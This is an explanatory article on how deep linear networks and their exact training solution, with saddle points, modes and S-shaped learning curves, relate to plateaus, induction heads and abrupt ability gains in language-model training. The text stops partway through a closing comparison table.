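# Deep linear networks as a model of plateaus and abrupt transitions in the training of large language models

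## What are loss plateaus, saddle points and deep linear networks?

A deep linear network is a neural network without activation functions, the nonlinear steps that ordinary networks apply between layers. It only multiplies its input by a series of matrices of adjustable numbers. It isn't practical for tasks such as writing text or recognising faces, but theorists study it because they can solve the equations of its training exactly, and because its training, like that of much larger systems, alternates between long stretches of no apparent improvement and rapid gains. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares such solvable cases to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, which physicists work out in full and then use to build intuition about harder problems.

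Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, also acquire some of their abilities abruptly during training. The question is how much of this a deep linear network can explain, given that a language model has activation functions, a mechanism called attention, and a training procedure far more complicated than the one the theory assumes.

### Loss, gradient descent and the starting point

To train a network is to adjust its weights, the numbers in its matrices. A loss function turns the network's errors on the training data into a single number, and lower is better. Gradient descent computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a small step the opposite way:

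θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

Here θ stands for all the weights together, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. A loss curve plots the loss against the number of steps.

Steps of finite size are hard to analyse, so theorists usually let η shrink towards zero. The sequence of steps then becomes a smooth path, called gradient flow, that obeys dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). Gradient flow has none of the overshooting and randomness that are common in real training.

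The starting weights are usually drawn at random from a bell curve centred on zero, and the width of that curve is called the initialization scale. It affects how much the network changes internally during training. Simon and colleagues illustrate this with a network of 200 neurons that learns to imitate a network of three, with the larger network's output multiplied by a fixed number. When the multiplier is 0.1, the weights grow a great deal and cluster around the directions of the three neurons. When it is 30, the weights hardly move, but the loss still falls. Theorists call training "rich" when internal features change substantially and "lazy" when they barely change. Small starting weights, like a small multiplier, push a network towards rich training, and most of the theory of plateaus assumes that the starting weights are small.

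### Plateaus, saddle points and local minima

A plateau is a stretch of the training curve where the loss, or the score on one task, barely changes. A saddle point is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero but a small move in some direction would lower the loss. The gradient is also zero at a local minimum, but no small move from there lowers the loss.

*Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) gives the example 5x² − y², which has a saddle point at x = 0, y = 0. From that point, the function rises along x and falls along y. Gradient flow that starts exactly on the x axis moves to the origin and stays there. If it starts slightly off the axis, it moves toward the origin but eventually leaves along y. It leaves slowly at first because the slope in that direction is proportional to y,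 which is still tiny. This slow period appears as a plateau on a loss curve.

A flat loss curve can therefore look as if training has reached a minimum when some direction still leads down. Dauphin and colleagues argue that in large networks, saddle points are a more likely cause than local minima. At a local minimum the loss curves upwards in every direction, which is very improbable with many weights unless the loss is already close to its lowest value. This argument relies on the mathematics of random functions, so they tested it on networks that learned to classify shrunken images. They found that points of zero gradient with higher error had a larger share of directions that led down. Those networks were tiny by present standards, so the result shows only that saddles are a plausible cause of a stall.

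A plateau need not involve a saddle. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies a common way of training language models, in which the learning rate stays constant for most of the run and then drops quickly. The loss stays high and improves slowly during the constant phase, then falls sharply once the learning rate drops. The paper proposes that the loss is shaped like a valley with a river along its floor. Large steps bounce the weights between the hillsides while still moving them downstream. Smaller steps let the weights settle to the floor, which reveals progress that the bouncing had hidden. The valley is a conjecture, but there is some evidence for it. Along a straight line between two saved copies of the model from the constant phase, the loss dips in the middle, as it would across a valley. If the conjecture is right, step size alone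 can produce a flat stretch followed by a sharp drop in the loss.

### A linear function with nonlinear training

A deep linear network with L layers computes

f(x) = W_L W_(L−1) ⋯ W_1 x, with L at least 2,

where x is the input and each W is a weight matrix. A product of matrices is itself a matrix, so whatever the depth, the network computes only a linear map that a single layer could also compute. As Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, put it, depth adds no expressive power here. But gradient descent does not get to adjust the product. It adjusts the factors, and this makes the equations of training nonlinear.

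Suppose the task is to output s = 1 when the input is 1. A one-layer network has a single weight w and a loss of ½(1 − w)², so gradient flow gives dw/dt = 1 − w. There is no plateau, because the weight moves fastest at the start, when the error is largest, and slows down as it approaches 1.

Now replace w by a product of two weights, a times b. The loss becomes ½(s − ab)², and gradient flow gives

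da/dt = b(s − ab)
db/dt = a(s − ab)

Each weight changes at a rate equal to the remaining error times the *other* weight. If both start at 0.01, their product is 0.0001 and grows at a rate of about 0.0002. A single weight that started at 0.0001 would give the same function and the same error, but it would grow at a rate of about 1, so the two-layer version starts five thousand times more slowly. As a and b grow, they speed each other up until the error nears zero, so their product follows an S-shaped curve, for which Saxe and colleagues found an exact formula.

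The slow start comes from a saddle point at a = b = 0, where both speeds are zero. Raising a and b together from there makes the product positive, which lowers the loss, while raising one and lowering the other makes it negative, which raises the loss. The only other resting points are the pairs with ab = 1, where the loss is zero. Citing earlier work, Saxe and colleagues note that the loss of larger linear networks with one hidden layer also has saddle points but no local minima apart from the global ones, so training can stall near a saddle point but has no worse local minimum to get stuck in.

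### Splitting a task into modes

A task with several inputs and outputs needs a matrix in place of the single target s. In a training set of two examples, the input (1, 0) might have the target output (2, 1), and the input (0, 1) the target output (1, 2). The input-output correlation matrix measures how strongly each output is associated with each input. Its entry in row i and column j is output i times input j, summed over the examples. Here its rows are (2, 1) and (1, 2).

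The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of simpler matrices. Each of these has an input direction, an output direction and a nonnegative strength s. Applying one to an input multiplies the input's component along the input direction by s and gives a result of that size along the output direction. The input directions are all at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. An input direction and its matching output direction together are called a mode, and s is the mode's singular value.

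The matrix in the example has two modes:

- One has strength 3 and the direction (1, 1). Feed in (1, 1) and (3, 3) comes out. On its own, this mode is a matrix with 1.5 in every entry.
- The other has strength 1 and the direction (1, −1). Feed in (1, −1) and the same vector comes out. Its matrix has 0.5 on the diagonal and −0.5 elsewhere.

The two matrices add up to the original. (Input and output directions coincide here because the matrix is symmetric; in general they differ.)

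The strong mode represents what the two examples have in common, and the weak mode represents how they differ. A network that has learned only the strong mode outputs (1.5, 1.5) for both inputs, which is right on average but doesn't distinguish them. The sum of squared errors is 10 for a network that outputs only zeros, 1 for a network with only the strong mode, and 0 for a network with both.

Saxe and colleagues showed that, for inputs like these and suitable starting weights, the matrix equations separate into independent a-times-b problems, one per mode, each with the mode's strength as its target. The strong mode grows first, so from small starting weights the error in the example stays near 10 for a while, drops to about 1, stalls again and finally drops to 0. During the second stall, the network is near another saddle point, where it has learned only the strong mode. *Silent Alignment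 in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) describes how the network's output appears constant during such a stall while the next mode grows from a very small size.

This movement from one saddle to the next is called saddle-to-saddle dynamics, and researchers have observed it beyond linear networks. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), formal results exist for linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks on particular kinds of data, but nobody has established the pattern throughout training in deeper nonlinear networks.

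### What a language model is and what its loss measures

Most large language models are transformers, a design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). These models read a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and give every token in their vocabulary a probability of coming next. They keep a vector for each position in the text and update these vectors layer by layer.

Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward part. Attention moves information between positions by giving each position a weighted sum of vectors from other positions. In a language model, the weights exclude anything later in the text. The model computes these weights, called the attention pattern, separately for each input. The feed-forward part works on each position separately. In the original design, it consists of two linear transformations with an activation function between them that replaces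 negative numbers with zero. Without that function and the constant offsets, it is a two-layer linear network. Attention can't be reduced this simply because its weights depend on the input they act on.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the loss measures how well the model predicts the next token. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token of real text, averaged over many tokens. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), proposes perplexity as a common measure of progress across AI developers. His counterpart at Anthropic, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity leaves out the later stage of reinforcement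 learning, which teaches a model skills such as solving science problems and writing code. The comparison with deep linear networks is also mostly about pretraining.

### What "sudden" can mean

People use the word for at least three different observations. The most literal is a drop in the loss during one training run. Deep linear networks show these drops, and small transformers can too on artificial tasks. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, trained a one-layer transformer on strings of 16 bits, where each output bit depended on three of the input bits. The loss had long plateaus and sharp drops, and at each drop the model learned the rule for one more output bit.

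A single ability can also improve suddenly during a training run while the average loss keeps falling smoothly, which is called an abrupt capability transition. For example, Baherwani and colleagues report that language models in the Pythia family suddenly became able to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The overall loss curve may not show the change because a single ability affects so few of the tokens in ordinary text.

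The third observation compares models of different sizes. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction unless they had at least 13 billion parameters. When such scores are plotted against model size, each point is a separate model, so the plot doesn't show how an ability changes during training.

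Researchers have disputed whether these jumps between sizes are real. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the best-known objection, due to Schaeffer and colleagues, that all-or-nothing scores such as exact match create a jump where the underlying loss improves smoothly. Wei and colleagues had themselves found, on six tasks, that the loss was already improving in models whose scores were still flat. They doubted that scoring fully explained the jumps, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where partial credit is not an issue. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) add that chance plays a role. At a given size, some random starting points lead to success and others to failure, and size shifts the odds. A plot with one model per size can therefore show a sudden jump where the odds change gradually.

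The second and third observations may be connected. In experiments by Baherwani and colleagues, models learned to continue a sequence at a different point in each run, but larger models learned earlier on average. At both 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten runs had learned it by the end of training, while some runs of smaller models never did. Someone who compared only the finished models would see the ability appear as model size increased.

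Grokking is a separate phenomenon, in which a network fits its training data early and improves on unseen data only much later.

The deep linear network predicts when each part of a task is learned within a single training run, so it applies directly to drops in the loss. It applies to a single ability only if abilities behave like modes, which is an empirical question. Using it to explain differences between small and large models requires a further assumption about how size changes learning times.

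## How abrupt is learning in large language models?

The loss curve of a language model falls steeply for the first few thousand steps, then bends and declines slowly and smoothly for the rest of pretraining. It usually has no visible plateaus separated by sudden drops, unlike the curve of a deep linear network that starts from small weights. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, measured this shape in models from 14 million to 7 billion parameters. With both axes on logarithmic scales, each curve is close to two straight lines that meet at the bend. The bend came at step 5,900 and a loss of 4.05 in the smallest model, and at step 4,600 and a loss of 2.64 in the largest. After the bend, doubling the number of training steps lowered the loss by about 1% in the smallest model and 4% in the largest.

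Most of this slowdown comes from conflict between tokens, in which deterioration on some tokens cancels out improvements on others. Mircea and colleagues found that the cancelled share rose from about 50% to 95% around the bend, which by itself cut the net improvement tenfold. Over the same period, the change in loss on a typical token shrank by about a third.

Different examples also have opposing gradients at some saddle points. In the two-example task above, once the network has learned only the strong mode, the two examples' gradients for the second-layer weights point in exactly opposite directions. But that plateau ends in a sudden drop in loss, and no such drop follows the bend in a language model's loss curve. The average loss alone therefore gives little reason to suspect saddle points.

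### The bump when induction heads form

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes one well-known exception. Each layer of a transformer runs several attention computations in parallel, called heads, each with its own attention pattern. An induction head continues repetitions. If the text contains "Mrs Dursley" and then "Mrs" again, the head attends to the token that followed the first "Mrs" and makes it more probable as the next token. This takes two heads in different layers. The earlier one copies information about each token into the position after it, and the later one uses that information to find the token that followed the first "Mrs".

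Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. To measure how much a model gained from a long context, they compared its loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. The gap was below 0.15 until the model had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion tokens it reached about 0.4, and it stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, which for large models is the first 1 or 2% of training. The average loss also fell faster for a while, which produced a small bump in the loss curve. The curve didn't steepen anywhere else in training. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, had no bump.

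Predictions of some tokens get worse during the bump. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, models were better by the end of the window at predicting the later occurrences of "Dursley", but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley".

The evidence that induction heads cause the gain is strongest for small models. In small models without feed-forward layers, removing the heads eliminated almost all of the benefit of context. When the researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer could form induction heads, one-layer models showed the gain too, and deeper models showed it earlier. For the largest models, the researchers had only about 15 saved copies per training run and removed no heads, so the evidence is only that the heads and the gain appeared at about the same time.

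Later work has made the timing more precise. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula for the number of updates U before the heads begin to form:

U ≈ e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Here B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the length of each sequence in tokens. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of steps before the onset by about 23%, and doubling the sequence length reduces it by about 35%. Model size had no significant effect on the onset in the range from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and the onset hardly varied between three random seeds (a seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting weights). The correlation between predicted and observed onsets was 0.986.

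One result fits poorly with an analogy to modes. In a deep linear network, a stronger statistical pattern in the data has a shorter plateau. The natural counterpart of a pattern's strength here is how often pairs of tokens repeat within a text. Aoyama and colleagues varied this frequency while holding batch size and sequence length fixed. More repetition made the heads strengthen faster once they had started to form, but the trend towards an earlier start was not statistically significant.

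In a small artificial task, the same transition comes after a real plateau. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a transformer that had to pick the right label for an item from examples in its context. It first learned to choose at random between the two labels in its context, and stalled there until its loss dropped suddenly and its accuracy reached 99.99%. Induction heads formed at the same time. But according to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, many heads in such controlled settings develop gradually, and the sharp transition comes from their combined effect.

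### Grammar in BERT

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger drop in BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. In every run, the loss fell steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000. At the start of the drop, some attention heads began to attend to words grammatically linked to the current one, such as the noun that an adjective describes. This pattern formed almost entirely within a brief window. The model's accuracy at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones rose sharply soon afterwards, while the loss was still falling.

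To test whether the attention structure mattered, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss that penalised attention between grammatically linked words. The structure did not form, and the jump in grammatical ability did not occur. Rewarding the structure instead gave lower loss early in training but a worse model later.

When the structure was suppressed, a different drop appeared earlier, at around step 6,000. Chen and colleagues infer that another useful strategy had been competing with the grammatical one and could now develop sooner. Suppressing the structure for only the first 3,000 steps produced a better model at step 100,000, although the advantage faded with longer training. In the exact solution for deep linear networks, each mode grows independently of the others, whereas BERT's grammatical ability depended on a structure that formed earlier and apparently competed with another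 strategy.

### One ability at a time, in ten runs

Because the average loss hides most individual abilities, researchers have to test for them one by one. The Pythia models suit this because their developers published copies saved throughout training. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended the collection to ten runs for each of five sizes: 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size differ in their starting weights and in how the data are ordered and packed into batches. Each run lasts 143,000 steps, with a copy saved every 1,000 steps after the earliest phase.

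Baherwani and colleagues used these runs to find when four simple abilities emerged. They tested each ability with a single prompt that had one correct next token. They counted an ability as present if the finished model ranked that token first, and said it emerged at the first training step where the model did so. They estimated this step by binary search over the saved checkpoints, taking the midpoint between the last failure and the first success. This only works if a model that has succeeded doesn't later fail, which they checked.

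The four tests were copying a sequence of numbers, completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two named people is the recipient in a sentence (indirect object identification). In all four, results varied between seeds and larger models learned earlier, as described above for copying. Even small models learned word completion early. Models often had not learned indirect object identification by the end of training, even with roughly 100 million parameters.

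They then asked what had changed between the last copy that failed and the first that succeeded. For each head, they took its attention pattern from the later copy, forced it onto the earlier copy, and recorded how much the probability of the correct token rose. Forcing the patterns of the 16 most influential heads at once closed most of the gap between the two copies. In the copying task, for example, one head had come to attend to the previous token and another to the token to be copied. Both heads were necessary for the task, and both had previously spread their attention almost evenly.

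The patching shows that the rest of the earlier network could already use the right attention patterns. But the earlier copy is usually only 1,000 steps older, and the researchers picked the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt. So attention was plausibly the last part to develop, but the patching can't establish that it held the network back throughout the long wait beforehand.

Evidence for that comes from artificial tasks where the right attention pattern is known in advance. In the 16-bit task from the previous section, for example, a transformer made almost no progress in 10,000 steps when each output bit depended on eight of the 16 bits. Baherwani and colleagues then nudged its attention towards the correct bits, using a technique adapted from Gopalani and Hu, and it solved the task in under 1,000 steps.

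In another task, the model saw rows of coloured cells and had to predict the next row, where each cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the row above. The rule is equally simple for any row length, but the plateau grew with the length, and with 512 cells no model made progress within 10,000 steps. With the nudge, the plateau lasted about 100 steps at every length. Giving the models more heads lowered the final loss in both tasks. The researchers suggest that each head searches separately for the right pattern, so more heads give more chances of finding it. That would help explain why larger language models acquire abilities earlier, but the researchers haven't tested the idea in language models.

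Their results seem to clash with those of van der Wal and colleagues, who found that the same runs develop very consistently. Average scores on standard tests varied little between seeds, except in two runs at 410 million parameters that had loss spikes. The results probably differ because the two groups averaged over different things. On two science tests, finished models of the same size agreed only moderately on individual answers, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Runs can therefore reach the same average while getting different questions right.

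Even within one training run, different prompts for the same copying task became solvable at different times. In the 410-million-parameter models, the most influential heads for two such prompts overlapped only partially, though far more than expected by chance. Copying may therefore be a family of related skills, which matters when trying to match an ability to a single mode. The abilities tested are also elementary, and all the models have fewer than a billion parameters, so it remains an open question whether more sophisticated abilities develop in the same way.

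### When the seed decides between success and failure

To study how chance affects whether a model succeeds, Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs split into two clusters, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that couldn't. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, except for a jump at three layers, the smallest depth at which any run succeeded.

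They found a similar split in a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values 80 times, each time continuing training on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions. When 5% of the data were questions, most runs scored near zero. At 10%, the scores formed two clusters, and above 20%, all runs scored about as well as guessing or better. A model three times as large was already past the split at 10%. The clusters differed mostly in whether the model answered in the required format, which is a modest skill. Still, the losses on the multiple-choice test also formed clusters, while the pretraining losses of the same models were distributed smoothly around a single peak.

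These are differences between finished runs. You can't tell from the final scores alone whether a failed run would never have learned or was stopped too soon, during a very long plateau.

### Sudden changes under a smooth average

Testing for one ability at a time finds only the abilities someone thought to test for. Another approach is to track the loss on individual tokens. Barez and colleagues describe a study that did this for a million tokens of held-out text across five pretraining runs. The loss on some tokens rose or fell suddenly, at similar points in each run.

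Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, split the loss further. When the weights move a little, a token's loss changes by roughly the gradient times the movement. They divided the movement into components along the directions in which the loss curves most sharply, and calculated how much each component contributed to the change in loss. Then they grouped tokens whose loss had changed at similar times along the same direction.

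They first tried this on a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves recovered the position of each digit in the answer but not the skill of carrying a one. In the best group, only 51% of the tokens involved a carry, compared with 97% when the loss was split by direction. About a third of the groups had their sharpest change after the average loss had flattened.

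In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the method identified grammatical patterns, such as the use of "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The total loss on those tokens still fell smoothly, because a sharp drop along one direction can be hidden by gradual changes along others. These sharp drops count as sudden learning only if each direction corresponds to a skill, which Kangaslahti and colleagues assume.

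### Plateaus before facts

Learning facts can produce a clear plateau. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on short biographies of invented people, each with a birthplace, an employer and four other attributes. The models quickly learned how common each attribute was across the population. Their loss then stalled at the level an ideal model would reach without information about specific individuals. The models began to link people to their attributes only after this plateau.

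The plateau's length was almost proportional to the number of people. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the weights may be near a saddle point, or that the model may need to see several biographies of the same person before it can tell that the attributes belong to that person. They take the proportionality as support for the second explanation.

But a saddle point could produce the same pattern. With twice as many people, each appears half as often, and the correlations between names and attributes are half as strong. In the a-times-b problem, halving s halves how fast small weights grow, so the stall lasts about twice as long.

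Another experiment makes a purely statistical explanation less likely. The researchers saved the attention patterns of one model and imposed them on a new one throughout its training. When the patterns came from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau, even though it had to learn all the facts from scratch. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model, because they focused on the type of attribute and gave little weight to the person's name. Attention can't fully explain the plateau either, since recurrent networks, which combine information across positions differently, showed the same three phases. The plateau was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others.

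Learning a fact may involve more than one step. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes recalling a fact from recognising it, and reports that the two abilities emerge at different points in training, in a consistent order across model families and sizes.

### Are the jumps an artefact of scoring?

All of this assumes that the jumps are in the models and not in the scoring. Schaeffer and colleagues questioned that assumption in 2023, because steady progress on each token can look like a sudden gain on the task. Suppose that an answer has ten tokens, that a model gets each one right with the same independent probability, and that only a perfect answer counts. The model then succeeds on about 0.1% of questions when that probability is 50%, 11% when it is 80%, and 60% when it is 95%.

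The objection explains some reported jumps but not all. Zhao and colleagues note that, by Schaeffer and colleagues' own count, 8% of the tasks with the sharpest jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, still showed those jumps under smoother measures. A 2025 survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, also concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not others.

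For jumps within a training run, the usual reply is to point to continuous measures such as the probability of the correct token. Baherwani and colleagues found that this probability stays very small and then rises sharply between two consecutive saved copies of the model. But probability can also exaggerate a jump. If the loss on a token falls steadily from 6 to 4 to 2 to 0, its probability goes from 0.2% to 2% to 14% to 100%, so most of the rise comes at the end.

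Results based on the loss are harder to dismiss. Olsson and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both saw sudden changes in the average loss. Chen and colleagues still saw the transitions when they plotted them against the size of the weights instead of the number of steps. In the addition task, Zhao and colleagues replaced all-or-nothing scoring with the highest loss on any single token of the answer, and the runs still fell into clusters.

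A theory of abrupt learning in language models would therefore have to account for at least these observations:

- The average loss bends early and then declines smoothly, with few exceptions large enough to see.
- Some abilities arrive within a short stretch of training even by continuous measures, and the attention patterns they need form before them or at the same time.
- Supplying the right attention patterns shortens or removes the plateau in several artificial tasks.
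- The onset of induction heads depends on batch size and sequence length but hardly on model size or seed, while the arrival of several specific abilities varies widely with the seed and comes earlier in larger models.
- The plateau before a model learns facts grows with the number of people and shrinks when some of them appear more often.
- Blocking one skill can prevent a later one or bring a rival forward.

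## What is the exact solution for a deep linear network?

For a network with two weight matrices, Saxe and colleagues found a formula for how much of each mode the network has learned at any moment of training. The formula depends only on the strength of the mode, its size in the starting weights and the learning rate. Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks*, write that linear networks allow an exact solution for arbitrarily deep networks and arbitrarily structured data, which they call a "gold standard" of understanding. This slightly overstates the result, because the derivation restricts both the data and the starting weights. Under those restrictions, training thousands of interacting weights reduces to separate copies of the a-times-b problem.

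### From the loss to the equations of training

Suppose the training set consists of inputs x with target outputs y, and the network computes W_2W_1x. The loss is half the sum of squared errors over all examples:

L = ½ Σ ‖y − W_2W_1x‖²

The squared error is the first assumption. (Language models minimise the negative log-probability instead.) It makes each example's contribution to the gradient proportional to its error, y − W_2W_1x. When these contributions are added up, the data enter only through one matrix:

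E = C_yx − W_2W_1C_xx

Here C_yx is the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs, and C_xx is the matrix of correlations among the inputs. Two datasets with the same C_yx and C_xx produce exactly the same training, however much their individual examples differ.

The second assumption is that the steps are very small, so that gradient descent becomes gradient flow:

τ dW_1/dt = W_2ᵀE
τ dW_2/dt = EW_1ᵀ

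The symbol ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. Time t counts passes through the training set, and τ is 1 divided by the learning rate. As in the a-times-b problem, each matrix changes at a rate that depends on the error and on the *other* matrix.

The solution in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) requires steps small enough that even the strongest mode takes many passes to learn. In the notation used here, the learning rate must be far below 1/s for that mode. The weights then barely change within a pass, so it hardly matters whether the network updates them after every example or once per pass.

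The third assumption is that the inputs are whitened, which means that C_xx is the identity matrix. Different components of the input are then uncorrelated and equally large, as with the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the earlier example. Whitening is a common way to prepare numerical data, and with whitened inputs the network learns only from C_yx.

### Cooperation and competition

The singular value decomposition writes C_yx as USVᵀ. The columns of V are the input directions of the modes, the columns of U are their output directions, and S has the strengths on its diagonal. The next step is to describe the weights in terms of these directions instead of individual inputs and outputs:

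W_1 = AVᵀ and W_2 = UB

This is only a rotation of the coordinates, which does not alter gradient flow. The equations become

τ dA/dt = Bᵀ(S − BA)
τ dB/dt = (S − BA)Aᵀ

Each mode now has two lists of weights with one number per hidden unit. Column a_i of A connects the input direction of mode i to the hidden units, and row b_i of B connects the hidden units to its output direction. Their dot product, a_i·b_i, is the strength with which the network currently implements the mode, and its target is s_i. The dot product a_i·b_j of lists from two different modes measures crosstalk, which is how much an input along direction i produces an output along direction j. Its target is zero. Written out for one mode, the equation for the first list is

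τ da_i/dt = (s_i − a_i·b_i) b_i − Σ (a_i·b_j) b_j

where the sum runs over all the other modes j. The equation for b_i is the same with the letters a and b exchanged.

Saxe and colleagues describe the first term as cooperation and the second as competition. While the mode is weaker than its target, the first term moves a_i and b_i towards each other, so both lists grow and come to point the same way. If two modes rely on the same hidden unit, either mode's input activates that unit and triggers both outputs. The second term reduces this crosstalk by pushing the modes towards different combinations of hidden units.

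Competition makes the equations hard to solve, so the fourth assumption removes it. Under this assumption, each mode starts with its own combination of hidden units, described by a vector r_i of length 1. These vectors are all at right angles to each other, which requires at least as many hidden units as modes. Each mode's two lists start as multiples of its vector, a_i = a r_i and b_i = b r_i. All crosstalk is then zero. The remaining terms in each equation point along r_i, so the lists stay multiples of r_i and the crosstalk stays zero.

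Starting weights like these form an invariant manifold, a set of weight settings that gradient flow never leaves if it starts there. This holds only if the modes match the data. Wendin and Altafini (2025) show in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* that training can destroy the alignment between the two layers if they are aligned only with each other and not with the directions of the task.

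Each mode now obeys the two equations from the a-times-b problem, with τ restored:

τ da/dt = b(s − ab)
τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

### A conserved quantity and an S-shaped curve

Multiplying the first equation by a and the second by b makes their right-hand sides identical, so a² and b² change at the same rate and a² − b² stays constant throughout training. This follows from a symmetry of the loss, which doesn't change when a is doubled and b is halved, because their product stays the same. Wendin and Altafini give the general version, which needs no separation into modes. The matrix W_1W_1ᵀ − W_2ᵀW_2 is constant, and so is a similar matrix for every pair of neighbouring layers in a deeper network.

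Small starting weights also end up balanced because a² − b² is conserved. It equals (a + b)(a − b), so the difference a − b must shrink as the sum a + b grows. If a starts at 0.0015 and b at 0.0005, a² − b² stays at 0.000002. By the time the product ab reaches a target of 4, the sum is about 4, and the difference has fallen from 0.001 to 0.0000005.

The fifth assumption is that the two weights are equal from the start. Write u for the product ab, the learned strength of the mode. By the product rule, τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u), and with a = b this becomes

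τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population that grows until it reaches a limit.

The equation is easiest to solve through the ratio u/(s − u), the part of the mode that the network has learned divided by the part still missing. Its logarithm increases at the constant rate 2s/τ. In other words, the ratio grows exponentially from beginning to end, even though u itself seems to do nothing for a long time and then shoot up. Solving for u, with u₀ as its starting value, gives the S-shaped curve

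u(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀)

The network has learned half of the mode when the ratio reaches 1, which happens at

t_half = (τ/2s) ln((s − u₀)/u₀)

To go from 10% to 90% of the target, the ratio has to increase from 1/9 to 9. That takes (τ/2s) ln 81, or about 2.2τ/s.

Both times are shorter for stronger modes, but only the half-time depends on the starting weights. Smaller starting weights therefore lengthen the wait without changing how long the rise takes, which makes the transition look more abrupt on the loss curve. Saxe and colleagues (2018) show that the rise's share of the total training time approaches zero as the starting weights shrink to zero.

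*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* credits Fukumizu with an earlier exact solution, a closed form from 1998 that treats the weight matrices as a whole. It requires the two layers to start balanced in a particular sense. Saxe and colleagues do not need that condition, because they also solved the case where a and b differ. Their approach gives a learning time for each mode and extends to networks with more layers, where the growth law is different.

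### An example with three modes

Suppose a network has to copy three inputs to three outputs, multiplied by 4, 2 and 1. The training set consists of the inputs (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), with targets (4, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The inputs are whitened, and the modes have strengths 4, 2 and 1. Let τ be 1, and let every weight that belongs to a mode start at 0.001, so that u₀ is one millionth. The formulas give:

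| Strength of the mode | Half-time | Time from 10% to 90% | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.9 | 0.55 | 8 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 2.2 | 0.5 |

The loss is the sum of ½(s − u)² over the modes. It starts at 10.5 and drops to 2.5, then 0.5, then 0. With a learning rate of 0.001, τ would be 1,000, and the three half-times would be about 1,900, 3,600 and 6,900 passes through the data.

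Modes grow a lot during each plateau, even though the loss barely changes. By time 1, the strongest mode is almost 3,000 times its starting size, but it is still below 0.1% of its target, and the loss has only fallen from 10.5 to 10.49. When the strongest mode is half learned, the second-strongest has grown about 2,000-fold and the third about 45-fold.

In this solution, all the modes grow from the start, at different exponential rates, rather than one after another. If the task had no mode of strength 4, the network would still learn the mode of strength 2 at time 3.6.

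If the starting weights made u₀ a thousand times smaller, the half-times would increase to about 2.8, 5.4 and 10.4, but the times taken to rise from 10% to 90% would stay the same.

### The same task with a single layer

A single weight matrix W obeys τ dW/dt = C_yx − W on the same data. Each mode then has one weight w, with τ dw/dt = s − w, and if it starts near zero the solution is

w(t) = s(1 − e^(−t/τ))

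Every mode reaches half its target at 0.69τ, whatever its strength, and as in the earlier one-weight example, there is no wait. The loss curves of the two networks look very different:

| Time | Loss with two layers | Loss with one layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 10.49 | 1.42 |
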